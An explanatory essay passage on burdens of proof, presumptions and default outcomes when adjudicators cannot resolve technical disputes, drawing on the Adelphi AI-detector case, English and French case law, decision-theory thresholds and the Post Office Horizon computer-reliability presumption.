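# Burden of proof and default outcomes when adjudicators cannot resolve a technical dispute

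## What happens when a decision-maker cannot tell who is right

A burden of proof is a rule, fixed before anyone hears a dispute, about which side loses if the decision-maker remains unconvinced. Courts apply such rules to nearly every kind of claim. Benefits agencies, licensing authorities, university disciplinary boards and the appeal desks of online platforms use them too, often without calling them burdens of proof. The rule usually has no effect on the outcome, because the judge or official reaches a view on the evidence. Technical disputes carry a clear risk that they won't, since a lay decision-maker may have to say whether a computer produced a false record, or whether software judged somebody correctly, with a qualified expert on each side. Researchers who design ways to supervise AI systems have met the same difficulty, because some of their schemes require a person to choose between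 two AI systems whose arguments that person cannot fully check.

### A disputed essay

In autumn 2024 a first-year student at Adelphi University in New York submitted an essay for a world civilization course. Turnitin, a program that screens student work, scored it as 100% AI-generated. The professor gave the essay a zero and accused the student of using AI improperly, according to *Court Rules That University Must Expunge Record for Student* (2026), a summary of the case by the law firm LCW. The student appealed, lost, and sued. Newsday reported that the university defended Turnitin in court as "reliable, accurate and an important tool". On 28 January 2026 Judge Randy Sue Marber ordered the university to clear his record. She wrote that its finding was "without valid basis and devoid of reason", as quoted in Rutgers Bloustein School's *Samuel Quoted in AI Lawsuit Against Student* (2026).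 LCW attributes the ruling to the lack of a fair process.

Suppose the process had been faultless. An independent panel hears the appeal. The university's expert testifies that the detector rarely misclassifies essays of this length. The student's expert testifies that it makes mistakes on prose that a student has run through grammar-correcting software. Both have data, and neither concedes. The panel members teach history, chemistry and law, and after two days they do not know who is right. They must still decide whether the violation goes on the student's record.

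The panel here is the *adjudicator*, meaning whoever must decide, whether a judge, jury, agency or appeals body. The student is the *affected person*, who lives with the consequences. A dispute is *unresolved* when the adjudicator has heard both sides and still cannot tell which is right. The *default outcome* is the result that then follows.

Several rules combine to produce that outcome. Before the panel weighs anything, the university must meet the *burden of production*, the duty to bring enough evidence for an issue to be worth considering. The detector's report probably meets it, but a professor's hunch alone might not, and then the case would end without the student having to answer. The *burden of persuasion* determines who loses if the panel has heard everything and remains unconvinced. If the university bears that burden, the violation comes off the record. Lawyers use "burden of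 proof" for either duty, which often causes confusion.

The *standard of proof* sets how convinced the adjudicator must be. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, while most civil courts require only that a claim be more likely true than not. In the lecture *Some Questions of Proof and Probability*, UK Supreme Court justice Leggatt (2023) explains why the civil standard is lower. If a claimant's story is true, she has a right to the money, and if it is false, the defendant has an equal right to keep it, so neither deserves extra protection against mistakes. It is debatable whether a finding of cheating is closer to a debt or to a conviction. The detector's 100% score does not meet any standard by itself, because it is the share of the text that the program classed as machine-written and does not measure how often the program is wrong.

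Now suppose the university's code treats any essay that scores above 80% as AI-written unless the student shows otherwise. This is a *rebuttable presumption*, which means that once the university proves one fact (the score), the panel must treat another (the cheating) as true unless the student rebuts it. What the student must do to rebut it varies between legal systems. Under the US federal *Rule 301. Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally*, the party opposing the presumption only has to produce evidence against the presumed fact, and the burden of persuasion stays with the party who had it at the start. The official comment on the Minnesota Legislature's *Rule 301. Presumptions in General in Civil Actions and Proceedings* likewise limits the presumption's effect to the burden of producing evidence. Under a rule of this type, a student who brings no evidence loses, but if he brings an expert,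 the university must still persuade the panel. Under a stronger rule that requires the student to disprove the cheating, he loses even with the expert if the panel remains unsure.

A code could also skip the presumption and require accused students to prove that they wrote their own work. This is a *reversed burden*, in which the opposing side must disprove a point that the accuser would normally have to prove. A rule can reverse the burden without being called a reversal. The US Department of Labor once had a rule that benefits claimants won whenever the evidence was evenly balanced. In substance, this shifted the burden of persuasion, and Justice O'Connor treated it that way when she wrote for the Supreme Court in 1994.

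Appeals can take months, and the university must decide whether the student's zero stands in the meantime. This *interim default* can matter more to him than the final ruling if a scholarship depends on the grade. Which arrangement a university should choose depends largely on *error costs*, the harm that a wrong decision does in each direction.

### Why "probably" becomes yes or no

Once a court has applied these rules, it treats the disputed fact as settled, even if doubts remain. In the English case *Re B* (2008), Lord Hoffmann described fact-finding as "a binary system in which the only values are 0 and 1" (quoted in Whitehouse's 2021 note for barristers, *Burden of Proof Where the Court Isnt Impressed with the Evidence*). If the party with the burden fails to discharge it, the value is 0 and the court treats the event as never having happened.

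Rounding of this kind can go wrong in a technical dispute because one finding often depends on another. Leggatt retells a family case about a baby who depended on bottled oxygen. Either the supply had never gone off, or a student nurse had turned it off by accident, or the mother had done so on purpose. Counsel wanted the judge, Mr Justice Mostyn, to decide first whether the tap had been off and then who was responsible. Mostyn refused, and used made-up figures to explain why. If there is a 55% chance that the tap was off, and a 60% chance that the nurse did it if it was off, each finding passes the "more likely than not" test, and together they would lead to a finding against the nurse. Yet the chance that she turned off the oxygen is 0.60 × 0.55, or 33%. The Adelphi panel could make the same mistake if it found first that the detector works on edited prose and then that the editing went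 beyond correcting grammar, but ignored its uncertainty about each.

Leggatt thinks the percentages illustrate a sound point but would rather judges avoided them, because nobody has a method for measuring a 55% probability that a tap was off. The Court of Appeal has gone further and called such percentages "pseudo-mathematical".

### Balanced, missing or not understood

Adjudicators who say they cannot decide may mean that the evidence is evenly balanced, that it is missing, or that it is all there but they cannot understand it. Burden rules treat these situations alike, though they suit some much better than others.

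The usual justification for a burden of persuasion is that a court must reach a decision, so it needs a tie-breaker when the evidence is evenly balanced. The rule works well for a true tie. If the two stories are equally probable, a default for either side will be wrong half the time, so lawmakers can choose the one whose mistakes do less damage. Leggatt accepts this theory but doubts that it describes much that happens in court, since nobody can weigh evidence finely enough to find two probabilities exactly equal. He knows of one case, *Morris v London Iron and Steel* (1988), in which a tribunal had to decide whether an employee had resigned or been sacked. The tribunal called the probabilities "equally balanced", then said that it felt unable to prefer either version. Leggatt believes it meant only that it could not choose between them, which is different from finding them equally probable.

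On one view, the burden of persuasion exists mainly for cases where the evidence is too thin to settle the dispute. The leading English case concerns the *Popi M*, a ship that sank in deep water in the Mediterranean in near-perfect weather. Her owners, claiming on their insurance, blamed a collision with a submarine, while the insurers blamed years of wear. The trial judge found the submarine theory extremely improbable and the wear theory almost impossible. Thinking he had to choose between them, he accepted the submarine theory. The House of Lords reversed his decision in 1985. Lord Brandon said the judge could instead have held that the owners had not proved their case.

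To explain what was lacking, Leggatt separates how probable a claim is on the evidence from how much evidence there is. If a jar holds 100 black and white marbles, a draw of 20 might give 13 black (65%) and a draw of 70 might give 40 black (57%). The second draw shows a smaller black majority but is much stronger evidence that most of the marbles in the jar are black. He applies this distinction to a puzzle that evidence scholars have argued over since 1971. A blue bus runs somebody down, and the only evidence about whose bus it was is that the defendant operates 80% of the blue buses in town. Two thirds of those who answered a poll at his lecture thought this proved the claim. Leggatt, like most scholars, thinks it does not, because the figure makes the claim probable but is too slight and unspecific to support a finding about one bus on one street. A detector score on its own has the same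 weakness, because it is a judgment about texts of a certain type applied to a single essay.

The burden of proof also gives the party who needs a finding a reason to look for documents before the hearing, since they will lose if they have no evidence. Leggatt calls this arrangement both efficient and just, but it can be harsh when no evidence is left to find. In *Constandas v Lysandrou* (2018), which Whitehouse describes, a man claimed half a London house based on a £600 down payment made in 1959. The judge found neither him nor his relatives reliable, could not say who had paid, and dismissed that claim.

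A court that does not understand a technical dispute cannot simply fall back on the burden of proof. In *Stephens v Cannon* (2005) an English court had to value a building that existed only as plans. A jointly appointed expert put it at £1.9 million and one party's own expert at £1.5 million. The master, the judicial officer hearing the case, said he could not prefer either without setting himself up as an expert, according to isurv's *Stephens v Cannon*, a case summary for surveyors. He relied on the burden of proof, and the claimants lost the point. The Court of Appeal reversed him. He might well have reached a conclusion if he had worked through the experts' disagreements feature by feature. A court may resort to the burden only after it has tried and failed to make a finding, and its judgment must normally show the parties that it tried and why it failed. Two years later, in another case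 that Whitehouse cites, Lord Justice Auld softened that ruling's use of the word "exceptional" and called the burden of proof "a respectable and useful part" of the law.

Lord Justice Stuart-Smith gave a fuller version of the advice to work through the reasons in *Loveday v Renton*, a case about whether whooping cough vaccine could cause brain damage in infants. He held that an eminent witness's opinion is not enough, and that the court must examine the reasons behind it and how far the evidence supports them. MDDUS's *Trusting the experts* reproduces the passage for doctors. A lay judge can assess reasons based on the features of a building, but the method fails when the judge cannot understand the reasons, as might be the case for a panel faced with two statistical analyses of a neural network.

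The case for the burden rule gets weaker in several ways when the panel cannot follow the evidence. A party who loses for lack of evidence had, in the relevant sense, no case, but one who loses because the panel could not follow the proof may have had a case that any competent statistician would have accepted. The threat of losing also does little to help, because more evidence from an expert the panel already cannot follow adds to its confusion. Worst of all, the side that wins by default now benefits from that confusion. If the university has the burden of proof, the student's expert can help the student win by being hard to follow, even if wrong, and the university's expert has the same temptation if the burden is reversed.

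A respectable argument for ruling against a party that bears the burden of proof, even when its case is sound, is that its job includes making the case intelligible to the adjudicator it actually has. This is fair when the party caused the confusion itself. It is much less fair when the other side caused it, and a lay panel will seldom be able to tell which has happened. The panel may not even notice that it has failed to understand the dispute, because two confident experts who contradict each other look very much like an even balance to someone who can follow neither.

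### From the Roman oath to the duty to decide

Roman judges could decline to decide a case they found unclear. Aulus Gellius, in *Noctes Atticae* (translated 1927), describes a case from his early days as a private judge in the second century. A man of known honesty sued a known liar for the return of a loan, but had no documents or witnesses. Gellius's friends, who were experienced advocates and in a hurry, told him to find for the defendant because nobody had proved the debt by the usual means. The philosopher Favorinus told him to follow a custom that Cato had recorded: where there is no proof, believe the better man, and if the two are equally good or equally bad, believe the defendant. Gellius thought himself too young to condemn anyone on character, but could not bring himself to find for the liar. He swore an oath that the matter was not clear to him (*non liquet*), which released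 him from giving judgment.

Gellius had three possible default outcomes when he judged a claim over a small debt. His friends' rule put the whole burden of proof on the claimant. Cato's rule favored the party of better character, and the defendant if the two were equal. Swearing an oath let Gellius leave the dispute undecided. He understood what the parties were telling him but lacked proof. McGinn's *Communication and the Capability Problem in Roman Law* discusses the case as part of its study of the built-in obstacles that keep courts from correct decisions. Many of these obstacles concern the kind and quality of the information that reaches the fact-finder.

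Most modern legal systems no longer let a judge decline to decide a case. The best-known rule is Article 4 of the French Civil Code, which dates from March 1803 and is printed in its original form in Criminocorpus' *Le code civil* (2024). Under it, a judge who refuses to judge on the pretext that the law is silent, obscure or insufficient may face prosecution for denial of justice. The article covers gaps in the law but does not mention gaps in the evidence, for which a judge could always hold that the claimant had failed to prove the claim.

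France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, has extended the ban on denial of justice to cases where evidence is lacking. In June 2006 it quashed a decision against a woman seeking interest on unpaid maintenance. The lower court had rejected an expert's calculation and then dismissed her request because it had no better one. The higher court held that it should have ordered whatever inquiries were needed to determine the sum. Perrot (2006), in *Office du juge*, found the reference to denial of justice surprising, because a judge who dismisses a claim for lack of proof has decided it. But he welcomed the message that judges should use all their powers of inquiry before giving up.

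The Cour de cassation ruled the same way in November 2024, in a case about cartons of Hermès goods stolen from an airport warehouse in 2010. The insurer had paid out €1,042,070.31. The appeal court accepted that the theft had happened but awarded nothing, because the only list of the stolen goods was Hermès's own. The Cour de cassation held that a judge who finds that a loss exists may not refuse compensation because the proof of its amount is poor. Ben Hadj Yahia (2024), in *L'obligation pour le juge de statuer sur le préjudice*, objects that this shifts the burden of proof from the parties to the judge, although the code of civil procedure forbids judges to order inquiries merely to make up for a party's failure to bring proof. The objection is a good one where a party could have kept better records. Where a judge cannot understand the evidence, the power to commission more of it may not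 help. In *Stephens v Cannon* there was already a jointly appointed expert, and the master could not choose between his figure and the other one.

Adjudicators who must decide without knowing who is right can rely on a presumption to set the default outcome. In "On Presumption" (1983), the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit analysed a presumption as a rule for someone who has to act before settling what to believe. Given one fact, the person is to proceed as if another were true, unless and until there is sufficient reason to think it false. The rule helps a stalled deliberation move forward but adds nothing to the evidence. Panel members who uphold the violation because of a presumption therefore need not believe that the student cheated, and should not write as though they did. Crummey (2025), in *Presumptions as Moral Heuristics*, draws on Ullmann-Margalit's work and likewise describes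 the presumptions that courts use as practical instructions on how to proceed until someone meets an evidentiary burden.

Ullmann-Margalit's account applies whenever deliberation stalls, not only when there is a tie. It also shows that someone chose which side the rule favors. She pointed out that under trial by ordeal, an accused man faced punishment unless he cleared himself, the reverse of the presumption of innocence that now seems obvious.

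The words "unless and until" cause difficulty in technical disputes because they assume an adjudicator who will recognise a sufficient reason. If the panel cannot follow the student's expert, it cannot tell whether she has rebutted the presumption. When the rule demands disproof, the presumption then becomes impossible to rebut before this panel, however good her evidence is. A rule like the American one, which asks only for some evidence on the other side, leads to the opposite error, because almost any expert willing to testify can rebut the presumption, however bad the testimony.

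## How to choose a default: error costs, access to evidence and behaviour

Whoever writes a burden rule chooses which mistakes to accept. The choice depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, how often it would happen, and how people behave once they know the rule.

### Weighing the two mistakes

In 1968 the American legal scholar John Kaplan applied decision theory, the study of rational choice under uncertainty, to verdicts. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13 Kaplan, "Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process"*, lecture notes for a philosophy of law course, sets out his reasoning. A court can err in either direction, so it should choose the verdict with the smaller expected harm, which is the harm of a mistake multiplied by its probability.

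Let G be the cost of wrongly granting a claim, D the cost of wrongly denying it, and P the probability that the claim is right. Granting is a mistake only if the claim is wrong, so its expected cost is (1 − P) × G. Denying is a mistake only if the claim is right, so its expected cost is P × D. Granting is cheaper when P × D exceeds (1 − P) × G. Solving for P, the court should find for the claimant when

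P > G / (G + D)

Kaplan's version of the threshold is 1/(1 + Dg/Di), where Dg is the harm of acquitting a guilty person and Di is the harm of convicting an innocent one. Multiplying top and bottom by Di gives the same fraction as before. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is one half, which is the ordinary civil standard. If a wrong conviction is ten times as bad as a wrong acquittal, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%.

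The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two error costs, so multiplying both by the same factor leaves it unchanged. Courts often justify the strict criminal standard by how much the accused stands to lose, but Kaplow (2012) points out in *Burden of Proof* that high stakes also make a wrong acquittal worse.

MIT OpenCourseWare's notes raise several doubts about the formula. A juror may think that a verdict should state what happened, whatever the consequences of error. Kaplan also believed that the required probability should vary with the crime and even with the defendant, so one person could be convicted and another acquitted on the same evidence. These doubts matter less when a legislature or agency uses the formula to write a single rule for unresolved disputes, because the adjudicator has already tried and failed to find the truth, and the rule treats everyone in that position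 alike. G and D are still hard to estimate, and the formula does not settle whether a dollar lost by the treasury counts as much as a dollar lost by someone behind on the rent.

### A thousand contested denials

An adjudicator who can follow the evidence can estimate P, the probability that the claim is sound, from it. If the adjudicator cannot judge the evidence, they know nothing useful about the individual case and can only rely on the share of sound claims among disputes that end up unresolved.

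Suppose an agency's software denies benefits and 1,000 people contest the decision. Appeals officers settle 700 of the cases on the evidence. The other 300 depend on how the software matched records, and the officers cannot tell who is right. An expensive audit later finds that 120 of those 300 denials, or 40%, were wrong. The agency rates the harm of a wrongful denial (D) at 10 and the harm of a wrongful grant (G) at 3, because losing an income hurts a poor household more than an undeserved payment hurts the public. The default should be to grant, since the 40% share of sound claims exceeds the threshold of G/(D + G) = 3/13, or 23%.

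Now suppose claimants learn that unresolved disputes end in payment. People with weak claims start contesting their denials too, and the number of unresolved cases rises from 300 to 600, while the number of wrong denials among them stays at 120. The share of sound claims falls from 40% to 20%, which is below the threshold, so the better default is now to uphold the denial.

| | Unresolved | Wrong denials | Share of sound claims | Cost of denying all | Cost of granting all |
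|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before claimants react | 300 | 120 | 40% | 120 × 10 = 1,200 | 180 × 3 = 540 |
| After claimants react | 600 | 120 | 20% | 120 × 10 = 1,200 | 480 × 3 = 1,440 |

The generous default stops being the better choice at 520 unresolved cases, which is after 220 extra weak claims. An agency that audited only before introducing the rule would miss this change. To detect it, the agency would have to keep auditing a sample of unresolved cases afterwards, with more effort than an ordinary appeal receives. The error rate among the 700 resolved cases is a poor substitute, since the disputes officers cannot resolve may differ from those they can.

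The evidence scholar Vaughn Ball, quoted in Porat and Stein's *Liability for Uncertainty* (1997), argued that settling ties by how often such claims are true counts the same information twice. Jurors start from their sense of how common such events are and then add the evidence, so if they arrive at a balance, it already reflects the starting probability. Ball was right about true ties, but his objection does not apply to an appeals officer who was unable to weigh the evidence, because that officer has not yet considered how often such claims are true.

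When the two possible mistakes are equally harmful and the evidence is evenly balanced, the formula does not determine who should win. Porat and Stein give three reasons why civil courts then let the defendant win: there is no judgment to enforce, people with weak claims have less reason to sue, and most of us feel that taking money from someone does more harm than failing to give it. They would reverse the rule for job discrimination. Employers can nearly always invent an innocent reason for a decision, so many of these cases end in a tie, and letting employers win ties would not deter those who are biased.

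### Who can produce the evidence more cheaply

Some disputes stay unresolved only because nobody has produced the evidence that would settle them. Hay and Spier (1997), in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, ask which side should have to produce it if the aim is to keep litigation cheap. They use "burden of proof" to mean the burden of production. Their model assumes that both sides know what the evidence shows, that either can afford to present it, and that it will convince the court.

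If the claimant has the burden of proof, the defendant never presents evidence, because he wins by default if the evidence favours him, and presenting it would hurt him if it favours the claimant. The claimant presents evidence only when it supports her, so the expected cost is the probability that she is right times her cost of presenting it. If the defendant has the burden, the expected cost is the probability that he is right times his cost. The court should give the burden to the party for whom this expected cost is lower.

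Hay and Spier illustrate this with defendants who obey the law 90% of the time and claimants whose costs are 50% higher than theirs. Putting the burden on the claimant has an expected cost of 0.15 (0.1 × 1.5), against 0.9 for putting it on the defendant, so the usual rule that claimants must prove their case is much cheaper. With these figures, the burden shifts to the defendant when the first facts the court learns, such as a surgical instrument left inside a patient, are more than six times as likely after wrongdoing as after proper conduct. It also shifts when the defendant's costs are much lower. In the US Tax Court the taxpayer normally has the burden, although the government is demanding the money, because he has easier access to information about his own finances.

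In the benefits example, the agency holds the software's logs. If retrieving them costs the agency 1, hiring an expert to reconstruct them costs a claimant 20, and 40% of denials are wrong, then putting the burden of proof on claimants costs an average of 0.4 × 20 = 8 per denial, while putting it on the agency costs 0.6 × 1 = 0.6.

Porat and Stein argue that a party's better access to evidence is no reason to decide ties against it. Courts can order each side to hand over its documents, and a party that has complied no longer has the advantage. The threat of losing a tie will not make a dishonest party produce a damaging document either, because it will certainly lose if it produces the document and only probably lose if it hides it. An honest party may even hold back ambiguous evidence, fearing that every ambiguity will count against it. Hay and Spier partly answer these objections by pointing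 out that a claimant who must search a defendant's files herself may pay to read many useless documents.

Their model assumes that evidence always settles the question once a party presents it, and this limit matters more for technical disputes. The model is a good argument for making the agency open its logs, but it does not help decide who should lose when the officers have read the logs and still cannot interpret them.

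Access to evidence also depends on decisions made long before a dispute. The agency has readable logs only if it bought software that keeps them. Guerra, Luppi and Parisi (2024), in *Presumption of Negligence*, argue that presumptions in accident law affect how much people invest in evidence technology, how much care they take and how much of a risky activity they engage in. They want lawmakers to consider who would be the "best discovery-bearer" when choosing a presumption. On this view, making the agency lose disputes that nobody can follow gives it a reason to buy software that people can understand.

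*A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens* (Sanchirico, 2008) finds, by contrast, that when a dispute concerns how one party behaved, that party has the strongest incentive to behave well if the *other* party bears the burden of proof. So a rule that makes the agency prove that its software is sound might save money on evidence but give the agency a weaker incentive to build sound software.

### Conduct before the dispute

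Under the ordinary civil standard, courts take the parties' past behaviour as given and decide what probably happened. Kaplow instead considers how many people would have behaved differently under another rule. Some people have the chance to do something harmful, and others to do something harmless that a court might mistake for harmful. If courts accept weaker evidence, both groups face a higher expected penalty. This deters some harmful acts but also some useful ones, as when doctors avoid high-risk patients for fear of being sued.

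The best threshold depends on how many people in each group are close to changing their minds, and on what society gains or loses when they do. Fairly weak evidence should be enough where harmful acts are grave and easy to deter, and little useful activity would be discouraged. Kaplow would demand very strong evidence where the harm is slight and hard to deter but much useful activity is at risk. Decisions about the future, such as licences and drug approvals, are different because there may be no earlier conduct that the threshold could have influenced. They resemble a doctor's choice of treatment, and the analysis returns to something close to Kaplan's formula, with the size of the benefits and harms counted alongside their probability.

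Raising the threshold of proof can produce more mistaken findings of liability, because it deters fewer people from harmless activity and so more people who did nothing wrong come before the courts. The result in the benefits example flips for the same reason, since the rule there also changes who turns up.

Kaplow concedes that a lawmaker would need evidence specific to each context, which is not readily available. He replies that applying the civil standard properly takes nearly as much information, and that judges manage only because they do not try to apply it properly. The agency's switch to denying unresolved claims also raises a concern about fairness, because 120 people with sound claims lose money so that others will not bring weak ones, and a low total cost does little to justify that to them.

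*A Theory of Legal Presumptions* (Bernardo, Talley and Welch, 2000) includes the trial in its model. An employer hires a worker who can either work hard or shirk, sees only whether the project succeeds, and may sue if it fails. A companion paper, *A Note on Presumptions with Sequential Litigation* (Bernardo and Talley, 1999), gives the worker's chance of losing the suit as E / (bW + E), where E is the amount of evidence the employer presents and W is the amount the worker presents. The presumption is b, the weight the court gives to the worker's evidence. With equal amounts of evidence, the worker loses half the time if b is 1 and a fifth of the time if b is 4. If b is 0, the worker always loses.

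Bernardo and colleagues find that a strong presumption for the defendant stops lawsuits and encourages shirking. A strong presumption for the plaintiff encourages lawsuits and discourages shirking, while a moderate presumption leaves some of both. The best choice depends on how much the defendant's effort matters to society, what it costs to sue, and how much easier it is for a diligent defendant to mount a defence than for a shirking one. The defendant in their model is a worker, but could equally be an agency that may or may not check its software's denials. If the law strongly presumes the software right, few people will find an appeal worth the cost, and the agency can stop checking.

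The last of the three factors is the weak point in a technical dispute. The model assumes that shirkers pay more for favorable evidence because they have to search harder for it or coach their witnesses, so the court can infer something about who did the work from the amount of evidence. But if the adjudicator cannot tell a sound expert report from a misleading one, a shirker can buy a misleading report for the same price as a sound one.

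### Charging the uncertainty to whoever caused it

Porat and Stein think courts should consider why the evidence is deficient. They use the term "evidential damage" for conduct that weakens another person's ability to prove a case, and they want courts to hold people liable for causing it carelessly. Their first example is *Summers v. Tice* (California, 1948). Two hunters negligently fired towards a man, and one shot hit him, but nobody could tell whose. Each hunter had either wounded him or, by also firing, made it impossible to prove that the other had. The court placed the burden on each hunter to prove that he had not caused the injury.

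Porat and Stein use a hospital example to show how they would measure the damage. A patient has a 75% chance of recovery if surgeons operate promptly. They negligently delay, the chance drops to 25%, and he does not recover. Of 100 such patients, 75 do not recover. Of these, 25 would not have recovered even with prompt surgery, and the delay harmed the other 50. The chance that he is one of the 50 is 50/75, so Porat and Stein would award him 67% of his loss. A court that paid only for the increased risk would award 50%.

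A party can also do evidential damage by adding information. In another example, partners at an accounting firm turn a woman down for promotion. Some remark that she should dress more femininely, and others that she is abrasive. The remarks support a finding of discrimination and an innocent explanation equally well, so they cannot establish either. An expert who buries a simple question under a dozen analyses could have a similar effect.

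Porat and Stein propose that, when the parties are in the same lawsuit, a tie should go against a defendant who carelessly damaged the evidence, as an alternative to compensation. Otherwise, defendants have little reason to preserve records that might hurt them, because uncertainty works in their favor. Courts already punish deliberate destruction by assuming that the missing evidence was bad for whoever destroyed it, but in most places they do not penalize carelessness. One exception is Alaska, whose Supreme Court held in 1994 that a hospital's negligent failure to keep records justified shifting the burden of persuasion in a malpractice case. In the Petrie-Flom Center's *Judicial Opinions* (2014), Stein wrote that another American malpractice ruling came very close to adopting the doctrine. It spared a patient from having to prove that a later doctor would have acted on a correct diagnosis.

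The proposal solves only part of the problem, because the adjudicator must now decide who caused the uncertainty and whether that person was careless. If the claimant's expert says that the agency's software should have logged each step and the agency's engineer says that no such system could, officers who could not follow the first dispute will probably not follow this one either. Porat and Stein would let judges presume carelessness, since parties can usually foresee what evidence a lawsuit will need. That presumption helps when records have vanished, but it is harder to justify when the complaint is that someone's evidence is too complicated, because honest evidence may have to be complicated. Claimants can also abuse the rule. A woman injured by a drug her mother took might hide what she knows about who made it if she fears that company is bankrupt, hoping that the other manufacturers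 will pay. Porat and Stein accept that the doctrine will occasionally cause such injustices. Where experts disagree because the science is unsettled, nobody has been careless, so the doctrine does not settle the dispute.

### Splitting the loss, drawing lots and sending the case up

The adjudicator does not have to give either side everything. If a court awards a claimant 60% of the money because her claim is 60% likely to be right, its decision will always be partly right and partly wrong. Porat and Stein calculate that, when the stakes are equal, a court that finds for the likelier side gives the wrong party, on average, the smaller of the two probabilities times the sum in dispute. A court that splits the money gives the wrong party 2 × P × (1 − P) times the sum, where P is the probability that the claim is right. For a claim that is 80% likely to be right, splitting misallocates 32% of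 the money on average, while finding for the likelier side misallocates 20%. At 50% the two methods misallocate the same amount. Splitting does better only if large mistakes are disproportionately harmful. If harm grows with the square of the error, splitting a balanced case halves the expected harm.

Dividing losses in proportion to probability works best where the same uncertainty recurs. Suppose three companies sold 51%, 29% and 20% of an identical harmful pill, and no patient can say whose pill she took. A winner-takes-all rule could make the first company pay every patient and the others pay nothing. Dividing each loss by market share makes each company pay roughly for the harm it did. *All-or-Nothing, or Something* (2021) notes that common law courts depart from all-or-nothing verdicts mainly over causation and the size of damages. In the Israeli case *Carmel Haifa Hospital v. Malul*,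 an opinion summarised by Versa argued for compensation in proportion to probability where the defendant was certainly negligent but the effect on the patient is inherently unclear.

Many decisions cannot be split, such as whether to record a violation against the Adelphi student. Where splitting is possible, it encourages people to bring weak claims, because every unresolved claim receives something. In the benefits example, paying half of each of the 300 claims would cost 870 if the harm falls in proportion to the payment, midway between denying everything (1,200) and granting everything (540).

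A coin flip would also cost 870 on average, so when the agency knows which default has the lower expected cost, a lottery can only do worse. When it has no idea, a lottery at least spreads the mistakes evenly between the two sides. Courts refuse to decide cases this way. Samaha (2009) writes in *Randomization in Adjudication* that flipping a coin to decide a case is among the gravest forms of judicial misconduct, although judges tolerate lotteries for military drafts and cases are commonly assigned to judges by lot.

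Samaha (2010), in *On Law's Tiebreakers*, defines a tiebreaker as a rule that operates only after the main rule has failed to separate the options, much as the second letter of a word affects alphabetical order only when the first letters match. An institution can prevent ties, for example by seating an odd number of panel members, or it can break them. Samaha compares three ways to break them: chance, a morally relevant consideration that the main rule left out, and a consideration it has already used. Ball's objection applies to the last of these. The choice hardly matters if ties are rare, but when 300 disputes in 1,000 stay unresolved, the tiebreaker decides nearly a third of the cases and deserves as much care as the main rule. An odd-numbered panel does not help if its members cannot follow the evidence, because they can still reach a finding by two votes to one without understanding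 the dispute.

The institution can also escalate the dispute to somebody better qualified. Under the grant default, the 300 unresolved cases cost 540, or 1.8 each on average, so even an expert who was always right would save at most 1.8 per case. An expert who is right 80% of the time would wrongly deny 24 sound claims and wrongly grant 36 weak ones, at a cost of 240 + 108 = 348. That saves 192, or 0.64 per case. Escalation makes most sense where both kinds of mistake have high costs, because any default is then costly. It also takes time, and the last person in the chain may still be unable to decide.

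### While the dispute is pending

In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court considered who should hold disputed money until the dispute is resolved. In 1972 the government stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after a state agency concluded from medical reports and a questionnaire that he was no longer disabled. He could dispute this in writing, but he could get a full hearing only after the payments had ended. He argued that the Constitution entitled him to the hearing first, but the Court disagreed.

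Justice Powell's opinion weighed the private interest at stake, the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure together with the probable value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards. These factors closely resemble D, P and G, but also include the cost of a better procedure. Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the Court had required a hearing before officials cut off welfare, which went to people with almost nothing else to live on. Disability benefits, by contrast, did not depend on need, and a worker who won his hearing would receive back pay. The Court also thought that doctors' reports made errors less likely than in welfare cases, which depended heavily on whether officials believed a witness.

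People disagreed about the error rate. Hearings reversed 58.6% of the decisions that people appealed after an internal review, but 3.3% of all decisions. The first figure leaves out people who did not appeal, while the second counts them all as correctly refused, though some had probably just given up.

An interim default needs its own calculation because its error costs differ from those of a final decision. Back pay makes a wrong cut-off less harmful if the claimant eventually wins, but it does not undo an eviction. Justice Brennan pointed out in dissent that Eldridge's family had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession. Wrongly continuing a payment also costs less than wrongly granting one permanently, if the agency can recover some of the money. Suppose a wrong cut-off during the appeal costs 6 and a wrong continuation costs 1. The agency should then keep paying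 if the probability that the denial is wrong exceeds 1/7, or 14%. If 20% of all pending denials are wrong, it should keep paying until it decides. It should still deny a group of finally unresolved claims with the same 20% share, because the threshold for those was 23%.

The relevant share is also different, because nobody knows which pending appeals will stay unresolved, so the interim default must cover all 1,000 cases and not only the 300. Whichever side the interim default favors gains from delay. An agency that has stopped paying has little reason to schedule hearings quickly, while continued payments give people a reason to appeal even when they expect to lose. The Court in *Mathews* counted continued payments among the costs of an earlier hearing. At the time, more than a year typically passed between the cut-off and a final decision after a hearing, and a claimant who could not afford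 to wait that long might drop a sound appeal.

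## The presumption that computers work: the Post Office Horizon cases

Criminal courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. The presumption was in force while the Post Office prosecuted many of its sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who run local branches, over cash that its accounting system, Horizon, recorded as missing. Horizon had faults that could make a branch look short of money when it was not. Courts convicted hundreds of people before the faults became known.

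### Section 69 and its repeal

Until 2000 the rule was close to the opposite. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a court could accept a computer-produced document as evidence of what it stated only if the party relying on it showed that there were no reasonable grounds for believing that improper use of the computer had made the statement inaccurate. That party also had to show that the computer had been operating properly "at all material times", or that any fault did not affect the document's accuracy (reproduced in part in Ministry of Justice, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, 2025).

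Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors to show that a computer was working properly before they could rely on its records, but this was not hard to do. In *R v Shephard* (1993), a shoplifting case, the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that the shop's tills were working properly, and thought that prosecutors would rarely need a computer expert. They still had to find a witness even when nobody seriously doubted the machine, and the section let defendants raise technical objections. One drink-driving case reached the House of Lords in 1997 because the breath-testing machine's clock was wrong, although nothing suggested that its alcohol reading was inaccurate.

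In the same year the Law Commission, the official body that advises on law reform, recommended repealing section 69 without replacement. It thought that most computer errors were either obvious or caused by someone entering wrong data, and that certifying every detail of a computer's operation was becoming impractical. A party might also hold a printout from someone else's computer and be unable to vouch for it. The Post Office argued for the change in its response to the consultation, according to Solicitors Journal's *reimagining access to justice in a digital age*. Parliament repealed the section in 1999.

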